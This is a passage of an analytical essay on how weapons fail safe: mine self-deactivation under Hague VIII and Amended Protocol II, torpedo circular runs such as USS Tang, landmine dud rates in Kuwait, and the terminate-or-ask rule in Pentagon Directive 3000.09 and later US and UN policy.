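Chatham House's *International Law Applicable to Naval Mines* (2014), a summary of a workshop of legal experts, gives two reasons for the one-hour limit. The limit lets a fleeing warship drop mines behind it to escape, and it protects merchant ships that pass later. In a current of half a metre a second, a mine drifts 1.8 kilometres in an hour and about 1,300 kilometres in a month.

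A purely physical safeguard suits the rule for anchored mines. The mine floats upward while its anchor holds it down, so the cable is always under tension. A designer can use that tension to hold a switch closed against a spring. If the cable breaks, the spring opens the switch and the mine can no longer fire. No sensor has to detect the break, because the loss of tension makes the mine safe. Rust or marine growth can still jam the spring.

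### How far states complied

The convention set no deadline for states without suitable mines, requiring them only to convert their stocks "as soon as possible". Its rules also applied only if every country fighting in a war had joined the convention, a condition that no war since has strictly met.

On 23 August 1914, the British Admiralty complained that German mines in the North Sea did not become harmless after a certain number of hours. *The Use of Submarine Mines* (1915) reprints the statement and adds that Italy protested to Austria in September, after floating mines reportedly destroyed several Italian fishing boats. The Admiralty was not a neutral judge, and its complaint doesn't quite match the convention. An anchored mine could lawfully stay live while its cable held, although states had promised to do their utmost to limit the time. Italy's complaint is closer to what the convention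 forbade, because those mines were adrift.

British restraint did not last either. By October 1914 the prime minister, Herbert Asquith, had ordered minelaying "on a Napoleonic scale", according to Dunley, who thinks arms control failed largely because mines were cheap and effective. That explains why navies kept laying mines better than it explains why they left them dangerous when adrift, since the spring and switch needed to disarm a drifting mine are also cheap.

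The Chatham House summary treats the convention as customary law, which binds even states that never signed it. But the text covers only contact mines, and many modern mines react to a ship's magnetism, sound or pressure. *Beyond Hague VIII* (Letts, 2014) sets out a broader principle that a state must keep some control over its mines, or be able to make them safe if it loses control.

According to the workshop summary, a mine that can distinguish warships from merchant ships need not switch off when it breaks loose. That ability is a much weaker safeguard than the spring, because it must still work after the mine has drifted to a place and depth where it may never have been tested.

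Iran's mining of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 seems to have failed Letts's test. Just Security's *Mined and Blockaded* relays reports that small boats laid the mines in the dark without mapping them, that some drifted, and that Iran could not find them all. Chatham House's *Why demining the Strait of Hormuz will be difficult* (2026) cites estimates of about 80 mines, mostly of types that deflect sonar. About 25 ships a day passed through the strait in late June, compared with 125 before the war. It is unclear how many mines were unanchored contact mines, so the one-hour rule may not have covered most of them.

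Iran said that two tankers hit mines in the strait on 25 November, according to a Reuters report relayed by BlackSeaNews (2026). Iran also said the ships had taken a route it had not authorised, so it had a reason to publicise the explosions. If the account is true and the mines dated from the start of the war, they had stayed live for almost nine months.

### Torpedoes that turn back

A torpedo that misses usually becomes harmless on its own, because its fuel or battery lasts minutes and, if it is heavier than water, it then sinks. The greater danger to the crew that fires it is that it will turn back towards them while still running.

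In the Second World War, a submarine's torpedo left the tube in a straight line, and a gyroscope then steered it onto the chosen bearing. If the steering failed during the turn, the torpedo could circle back toward the submarine. Amusing Planet's *The Submarine Sunk By Her Own Torpedo* (2019) counts at least thirty documented cases involving American submarines. Two were fatal, sinking USS Tullibee and USS Tang.

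On the night of 25 October 1944, the submarine Tang was on the surface of the Formosa Strait, attacking Japanese ships. Of the first 23 torpedoes it fired on that patrol, 22 hit and one missed, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Tang (SS-306)*. The crew had carefully checked the 24th, the last one aboard. Cold War Boats' *USS Tang (SS-306)* describes how it broke the surface and curved left. The captain, Richard O'Kane, tried to swing the submarine out of the way, but the torpedo struck near the stern about 20 seconds after firing. Seventy-eight men died and nine survived.

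At about 15 metres a second, the torpedo would have travelled some 300 metres in that time. American torpedoes of the period had a small propeller that turned as water flowed past and delayed arming. But a torpedo running in a circle can travel far enough to arm while still close to the submarine that fired it.

A better safeguard compares the torpedo's heading with its heading at launch. If the torpedo turns further than any planned attack would require, a switch cuts the motor and disables the fuze. The switch needs its own heading sensor, because a failed gyroscope that causes a circular run may not detect it. Designers face the same problem of shared causes of failure with the locks in a missile's fuze.

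Crews can also steer some modern torpedoes and shut them down through a trailing wire. Twenty seconds is very little time for a person to shut one down, so an automatic cut-off is still valuable. But a homing torpedo may need to turn sharply to follow its target, and a strict limit on turning could end a good attack.

Shutting down Tang's last torpedo would have sacrificed almost nothing, because it was already heading away from the enemy and the shot was lost. Holding fire with a Phalanx is different because the gun might still stop a missile.

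### Thirty days, then 120

The main rules on land mines that switch themselves off are in *Amended Protocol II* (1996), part of a UN treaty on conventional weapons. These rules are strictest for anti-personnel mines that an army scatters from aircraft or fires by artillery, rocket or mortar, since nobody can fence off these minefields in advance or record exactly where each mine landed.

No more than 10% of these mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each must also have a backup mechanism that makes it inoperable when an essential component, such as a battery, runs out. With both mechanisms, no more than one mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. The table applies these limits to 10,000 mines, assuming that nobody sets any of them off.

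| Time after laying | Mines that have blown themselves up | Mines left on the ground | Mines that still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Day 30 | At least 9,000 | Up to 1,000 | Up to 1,000 |
| Day 120 | At least 9,000 | Up to 1,000 | Up to 10 |

If self-destruction only just meets its limit, the back-up is allowed to fail in one in 100 of the remaining mines, because 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001. If 1,000 mines remain, 10 could therefore be live, and they look the same as the 990 dead ones. Someone who picked up 100 of the 1,000 at random would have about a 65% chance of handling at least one live mine, so deminers have to treat them all as dangerous. The back-up makes an accident much less likely but hardly reduces the work of clearing the ground. Dead mines also contain explosive, which a fire might set off.

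The limit for self-destruction is looser because more parts have to work. The mine needs a clock, a power supply, a detonator and a chain of explosives that all work when it is due to destroy itself. If each works 97.5% of the time and they fail independently, all four work only about 90% of the time. Any of these failures might leave a live mine.

Unlike a self-destruct mechanism, a battery runs down without anything having to work. If battery lives follow a bell curve with an average of 75 days and a standard deviation of 15, about one battery in 740 lasts beyond day 120. If self-destruction independently fails in one mine in ten, about one mine in 7,400 still works after that date, well within the limit. Heat and cold would make real batteries less predictable. The protocol requires the exhaustion to be irreversible, presumably so that a battery that stops in winter can't revive in spring.

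This back-up works only if the mine needs electricity to fire. A mechanical mine, in which pressure from a foot releases a spring-loaded striker, can stay live for decades.

The protocol is less strict about other mines. Scattered anti-vehicle mines need these features only "to the extent feasible". Anti-personnel mines laid by hand do not need them inside a fenced and marked area that troops watch, if someone clears the mines before the troops leave. States could delay compliance for older mines by up to nine years. The protocol does not cover anti-ship mines at sea.

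### What clearance teams found in Kuwait

The best-known field evidence comes from the 1991 Gulf War, before these limits existed. Small Arms Review reports that US forces used 117,634 mines in Iraq and Kuwait, of which 27,967 were anti-personnel. *Lessons Learned Using Landmines in War with Iraq*, by the American watchdog group POGO, gives a reported dud rate of 0.01%, which would mean about 12 duds, but a contractor clearing one of Kuwait's seven sectors found 1,977.

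Even if the other six sectors held none, that would be about 1.7% of all the mines used, or nearly 170 times the reported rate. If all seven held the same number, the rate would be almost 12%. POGO adds that other government studies found rates of 7% and more than 10% for mines fired by artillery.

The figures came from *Military Operations* (2002), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The Department of Defense replied that a draft contained factual errors and speculation, and POGO notes that the department disputes the clearance figures. The contractor's count is hard to reconcile with a 0.01% failure rate for self-destruction. But it is little evidence of whether the back-up failed, because a mine that didn't explode may still have a dead battery. The later standard would have allowed up to 118 of the 117,634 mines to still work after 120 days, and finding out whether more did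 would have required testing the duds.

Landmine Monitor's *United States* reports that deminers in at least 28 countries have cleared American anti-personnel mines, including some self-destructing and self-deactivating types. This confirms that such mines stay in the ground and have to be removed, but nobody can calculate a failure rate without knowing how many were laid.

### The gap in the barrier

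A mine can pass all three safe-state tests because it is designed to wait. A timer or battery can take weeks to make it harmless, and once the battery is exhausted, the mine stays harmless. Nobody is usually near the mine when it switches off, so switching off causes no immediate loss, even if a real enemy will attack next month.

Once the mines become harmless, they leave a gap in the barrier. The commander knows roughly when the gap will open and can lay more mines or send troops, but an enemy who knows the date can also wait for it.

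Repeatedly replacing mines that self-destruct is expensive. The National Academies' *Alternative Technologies to Replace Antipersonnel Landmines* (2001) notes that soldiers cannot recover or reuse American self-destructing anti-personnel mines. Keeping 10,000 thirty-day mines active for a year would take about 122,000 mines. If these failed at the highest rates the protocol allows, about 12,200 would remain unexploded, and about 120 of those would still work 120 days after being laid.

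Mines that expire also help the army that lays them. The National Academies warn that if a battle changes direction quickly, an army's own minefields can block its advance. In the Gulf War, some American commanders were reluctant to use mines partly for this reason.

The Ottawa Treaty of 1997 bans all anti-personnel mines, including those that switch themselves off. Its supporters object to exempting such mines because a live mine can be set off by a child as well as a soldier, however short its life, and because some fail to deactivate. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest number since 2020. That total doesn't separate out self-deactivating mines, so it is evidence of the harm that mines do in general.

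By a rough estimate, 10,000 mines that never switch off present 73 million mine-days of danger over 20 years, where a mine-day is one live mine for one day. The same number of mines that just met the protocol's limits would present about 460,000, roughly 160 times fewer. Most of that benefit disappears if an army keeps replacing the mines, because the ground then always holds 10,000 live ones and a child who walks across it is in as much danger as in a permanent minefield. The objection about children is therefore strongest for a barrier that an army means to maintain for years.

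Several countries bordering Russia now want such barriers. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have all left the treaty. Poland's withdrawal was the last to take effect, on 20 February 2026. Ukraine says it has suspended the treaty during the war, although Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty doesn't allow this.

*Amended Protocol II* still applies to the five countries that left, but it doesn't require them to choose mines that switch off. They can lay long-lived mines by hand along a border if they fence and guard the area. If an invader captures the area, the army that laid the mines no longer has to maintain the fence or clear the mines, and the invader has to do so only as far as is feasible. Long-lived mines could therefore be left unguarded in the kind of war these countries are preparing for, whereas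 battery-powered mines would still switch off when their batteries ran down.

Finland plans to acquire a million landmines. Overton (2026) criticises the plan in *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines* for the danger to civilians. If each mine became harmless after thirty days, a million would be enough to keep a barrier of 10,000 active for about eight years, replacing them as they expired. Mines without a time limit could do the same with a hundredth of the stock, so an army has a strong reason to prefer them.

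## The US rule that a weapon must end an engagement or ask

Pentagon Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomous weapons, requires a weapon that can't finish an engagement within its limits to end the engagement or get an operator's input. This works well if ending the engagement is safe or there is time to ask the operator, but for some weapons the directive covers, neither is true.

### The wording of 2012 and 2023

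The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the first version of the directive, required a weapon to complete an engagement within a period that matched its commander's and operator's intentions. If it could not, it had to terminate the engagement or "seek additional human operator input" before continuing.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) set the current wording, which adds a geographic area and other relevant "environmental and operational constraints", so the rule now covers a loitering munition that drifts out of its search area before its time limit expires.

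The 2023 version also replaces "seek" with "obtain". Read literally, the older wording allowed a weapon to request the operator's input, receive no reply and continue. Now the weapon needs that input before it continues, so it must stop if no reply comes, like the American bombers that turned back unless they received a "go" word.

Another change made the directive less strict, or perhaps just more realistic. The 2012 version required testing and training to "ensure" that weapons behaved this way. The 2023 version requires testing and training to provide "sufficient confidence" that weapons will, and officials decide how much is sufficient.

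The 2012 version had a separate provision for lost communications with uncrewed platforms carrying semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. If the link failed, such a weapon could finish attacking a target the operator had already selected but could not select a new one. The 2023 version omits this provision. The omission may have changed little in practice, because a weapon designed to start selecting targets when its link failed would count as autonomous and would normally need approval from senior officials.

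### When the rule applies

The rule requires a weapon to stop or ask when it can't stay within its limits on time and area, which is a different problem from uncertainty about what the target is. Such limits would not have stopped the Patriot battery from shooting down the British Tornado in 2003, because the crew misidentified the aircraft.

The "operational constraints" added in 2023 could help here. A commander might allow a battery to fire only while it had a direct link to headquarters. Losing the link would then trigger the rule, much as fog triggers a driverless taxi's fallback. This might have saved the Tornado, since that battery had no direct link, but it might also have stopped the battery from shooting down a real ballistic missile the day before.

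### Four weapons under the rule

| Weapon | What ending the engagement involves | Time to ask | Cost if the threat or target is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive gun, missile five seconds away | The gun stops firing | Almost none | The missile may hit the ship |
| Air-defence missile ten seconds from its target | The crew withdraws the radar beam or sends an abort command, if the missile has one | A few seconds at best | The attacker keeps coming |
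| Loitering munition with a working radio link | It circles, lands or crashes in a disposal area | Usually minutes | Usually a delay or a lost munition |
| Mine | A timer or an exhausted battery makes it harmless | Nobody is there to ask | A gap in the barrier |

If the gun's operator takes three of the five seconds to answer, a missile flying at 300 metres a second will be only 600 metres away. The gun then has little more than a second to destroy it before it comes within 200 metres, the minimum distance for a kill under the original Phalanx specification. Asking is therefore nearly the same as holding fire, which probably means taking a hit if the missile is real.

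Some air-defence missiles can end an engagement, though their debris still falls. A fire-and-forget missile usually can't end an engagement or request input from its operator. The directive classes such missiles as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the chosen target when it switches on. The safeguard is therefore almost entirely in the decision to launch.

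How well that works depends on how long the missile flies. Suppose that an anti-ship missile flies for five minutes without updates towards a ship that can move at 15 metres a second. The ship could by then be anywhere within 4.5 kilometres of its first position, an area of about 64 square kilometres. If other vessels are scattered at random, with an average of one per 100 square kilometres, the chance that at least one of them is also in that area is

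1 − e^(−0.64) ≈ 47%

For a one-minute flight it is about 2.5%. Firing from closer range, or only over emptier water, would probably protect other ships better than requiring the missile to end an engagement after an error it hasn't detected.

The rule suits a loitering munition best, because the munition can often either end an engagement or ask its operator. But a drone that nobody can call off might also comply. The Russian drone that attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 seems to have struck the place its programmers intended. An American drone built the same way might not break this rule, though it would face other requirements in the directive, including senior review and compliance with the law of war.

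The directive does not cover mines or unguided munitions. Excluding unguided shells makes sense because a shell cannot stop or ask for instructions. But a mine with a timer could easily meet a time limit, and treaties such as Hague Convention VIII already require some mines to become harmless.

### Minimising the consequences of failures

The directive also requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. This is useful for weapons that can't stop in time, because a designer can still limit the damage. If a gun firing 75 bullets a second locks on to the wrong object and its operator takes four seconds to stop it, it fires 300 bullets. If it fired one-second bursts and checked the track after each, it might fire only 75. But if each check took half a second, a real missile would come 150 metres closer during that time.

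The Department of Defense defines failure broadly in the 2023 version. Causes can include human error, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. A gun that doesn't fire at a real missile has failed under this definition because it hasn't performed as intended. But the consequences that designers must reduce are those of "unintended engagements", meaning force used against people or objects that commanders did not intend to attack. Those consequences don't include deaths aboard a ship whose gun didn't fire.

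In the comparison of losses for Phalanx, designers must therefore reduce the expected harm to friendly aircraft, (1 − p) · L_friend. The expected harm from holding fire, 0.68 · p · L_ship, counts only because they must reduce the risk to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which does not mean "never engaging targets". The drafters evidently saw that a weapon that never fires is perfectly safe by this measure but useless. They gave no method for weighing the two losses against each other.

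### The exemption for urgent defence

Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Before development, they must verify, among other things, that the weapon is designed to end an engagement or ask.

Weapons like Phalanx can skip this review. The exemption covers operator-supervised defences that protect crewed platforms or staffed installations against "time-critical or saturation attacks", which are too fast or too numerous for a person to handle one by one. The targets must be materiel, but the Pentagon counts aircraft and ships as materiel, so people may still be inside them.

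The terminate-or-ask rule still applies to exempt weapons, but the ordinary acquisition process checks their design, so the three officials don't have to. This is reasonable for a type of gun that navies have used since 1980, and another review wouldn't give its operator more time.

The exemption relies on the operator to stop mistakes. By definition, an operator-supervised weapon lets someone intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". When a Phalanx fires at an aircraft 1.5 kilometres away, the first bullets take about 1.7 seconds to arrive. If the operator sees the mistake immediately but takes two seconds to press the hold-fire control, the gun has already fired 150 bullets. Supervision probably won't save that aircraft, but it might save a second one, which fits Scharre's argument that a person can stop an error before the weapon repeats it.

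So the exemption mostly moves the problem to the operator, and to the earlier moment when the crew chooses between automatic and manual mode. This at least avoids requiring a decision in the last five seconds, when nobody can make one.

In 2023 the Pentagon extended the exemption to the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels, without requiring the attack to be time-critical or a saturation attack. This is odd, because holding fire is normally less costly when nobody is aboard. If L_ship is zero in the Phalanx formula, the break-even probability is

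p = L_friend / (L_friend + 0.42 × 0) = 1

Firing then never saves lives on average, and it takes lives if the target turns out to be a friendly aircraft. The calculation leaves out the value of the vessel and any people who depend on it. A robot boat protecting a crewed ship may be worth defending at some risk. But an uncrewed vessel on its own can often wait, so the case for exempting it seems weaker than for a warship.

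### Safe states in US safety guidance

The Pentagon's 2007 safety guide for unmanned systems is closer to the language of driving automation than Directive 3000.09 is. The guide calls for a way to abort operations and return the system to a safe state, if possible. The directive does not include that qualification, although many weapons may be unable to return to a safe state.

The guide also calls for an unmanned system that loses its command link to enter a predetermined state. This makes the system predictable but not necessarily safe, because a munition's predetermined state could be to continue to its target or to crash. For degraded operation, the guide calls for designers to provide contingencies for safety-critical failures and to prevent hazardous combinations of modes and hazardous changes between them. Hawley believes that soldiers took Patriot launchers out of standby in automatic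 mode in 2003, which would have been such a change.

For system safety, Directive 3000.09 relies on a broader standard, Military Standard 882E, which ranks ways of dealing with a hazard. Designers should remove the hazard if they can, then reduce it by changing the design or adding safety devices, and only then rely on warnings, procedures and training. Asking an operator depends on someone noticing a warning and answering correctly, so it ranks near the bottom, far below an interrupted explosive train.

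Adding degraded modes also increases the testing needed. Patriot's two settings, each with two positions, gave four combinations and eight ways to change one setting at a time. Adding a setting for whether the IFF works would give eight combinations and 24 changes, and a fourth two-position setting would give 16 combinations and 64 changes. The 2023 directive allows the Pentagon's operational test office to require tests of each new operating state, and says that changes to the possible transitions may require retesting the whole system.

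Some of the directive's less prominent requirements might have helped more in past accidents than the terminate-or-ask rule. Controls must clearly show which actions the operator needs to take and which the system will take, and must give feedback on the system's status. A display that met this standard could have shown the Patriot director that making the launchers ready would fire a missile. It could also have shown the crew of USS Gettysburg that their IFF was unreliable, if the system had detected the fault.

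### Critics and defenders

Some of the disagreement about the directive comes from misreading it. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop". Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, told Breaking Defense in January 2023 that the revision was "not a major policy change" and that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon.

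Human Rights Watch wants more than this rule. It campaigns for a treaty that would ban weapons operating without meaningful human control, and it has criticised the directive for letting the deputy secretary of defense waive senior review in cases of urgent military need. That is a fair worry, since commanders most want new weapons quickly during a war, when they have the least time to test the fallback. But the proposed ban would not give a Phalanx crew a safe way to hold fire.

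Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, has described the directive as a process for examining new uses of autonomy. That is probably the best defence of it, because reviewers can ask what a particular weapon does when it stops, which no general rule can settle. Its weakness is that reviewers don't have to ask what harm could result from stopping if the threat is real.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* raises a different problem. It can be unclear when an engagement has gone beyond what the operator approved. In the article's example, a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of tanks seen 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. According to the article, it is unclear whether the drones may then look for the tanks one by one.

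At 30 kilometres an hour, the tanks could each have moved 10 kilometres, so they might be anywhere in an area of 314 square kilometres. That is about twice the search area of LOCAAS, the munition that the Pentagon rejected as too likely to hit the wrong target. The rule is most sensibly read as saying that the drones should stop or ask, because the tanks the commander chose are no longer a group. Little would be lost by stopping if the drones could circle or come home. But a manufacturer could argue that the drones were still within their area and time limits and were hunting the same tanks.

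### The review ordered in 2026

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Donald Trump gave the Secretary of War, his administration's title for the defense secretary, 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the update was due by 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it.

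The memorandum sets two requirements that can call for different fallbacks. It requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor them and "take corrective action as needed". It also requires them to be robust, which includes maintaining performance "outside intended operating conditions". An automated car normally stops when it leaves its design domain, whereas a robust weapon in this sense keeps working. This fail-operational design may well be right for a ship's gun, but it would be a poor substitute for stopping in a loitering munition that could circle and request instructions from its operator.

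The White House also wants to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that American forces depend on. The Air Force had long ago objected to destruct systems on nuclear missiles because enemies might use them, and the White House extends that concern to manufacturers.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill on 10 June that would write the existing review process into law. The bill would require autonomous weapons to have methods for intervention or termination, and "fail-safe mechanisms to enable manual control". Manual control is a good fallback for a circling munition with a working link. But when a gun has only five seconds left to act, handing control to a person is not a fail-safe in the engineering sense, because the situation may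 remain just as dangerous.

The committee's draft would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could eventually provide data on weapons, which Cummings lacked and had to replace with data from self-driving cars. The draft would require the Pentagon's operational test office to ensure that weapons work against adaptive enemies, but the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

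A repository of failures would mostly record the harm done by weapons that acted, but a Pentagon order on drone defence goes some way towards recording the harm from not acting. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that on 5 November Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to log any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone systems as a "risk of inaction". The order covers approvals, not decisions about whether to fire at a particular drone.

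Still, a log of this kind could help officials estimate the harm caused by holding fire, if they also recorded what each drone went on to do. Without that record, a refusal that let a hobbyist's drone fly home would look the same as one that allowed an attack. Officials who see only a growing list of refusals might conclude that they should shoot more often, whether or not they should.

### Limits proposed at the United Nations

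States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the same UN treaty on conventional weapons that contains Amended Protocol II. A 2023 UN policy paper called for a binding agreement by 2026. Just Security reported in July 2026 that the talks had not met their main goals, partly because states disagree about how to define the weapons.

States have agreed more about practical limits. In 2023, the group of government experts that conducts the talks accepted that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. Draft articles that the United States and several allies submitted that year also listed mechanisms for self-destruction, self-deactivation and self-neutralisation.

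These measures would help most with weapons that search or wait for targets. A munition confined to 10 square kilometres for 20 minutes threatens far fewer bystanders than one that roams for hours, and self-deactivation protects people who arrive after the battle. The measures would help much less with a ship's gun such as Phalanx, which has an effective range of 1.5 kilometres, covers at most about 7 square kilometres and finishes an engagement in a few seconds. Those limits are already tighter than diplomats are likely to propose, and a friendly jet flying towards the ship can still fall within them. Self-deactivation would only make the gun hold fire, which the crew can already make it do.
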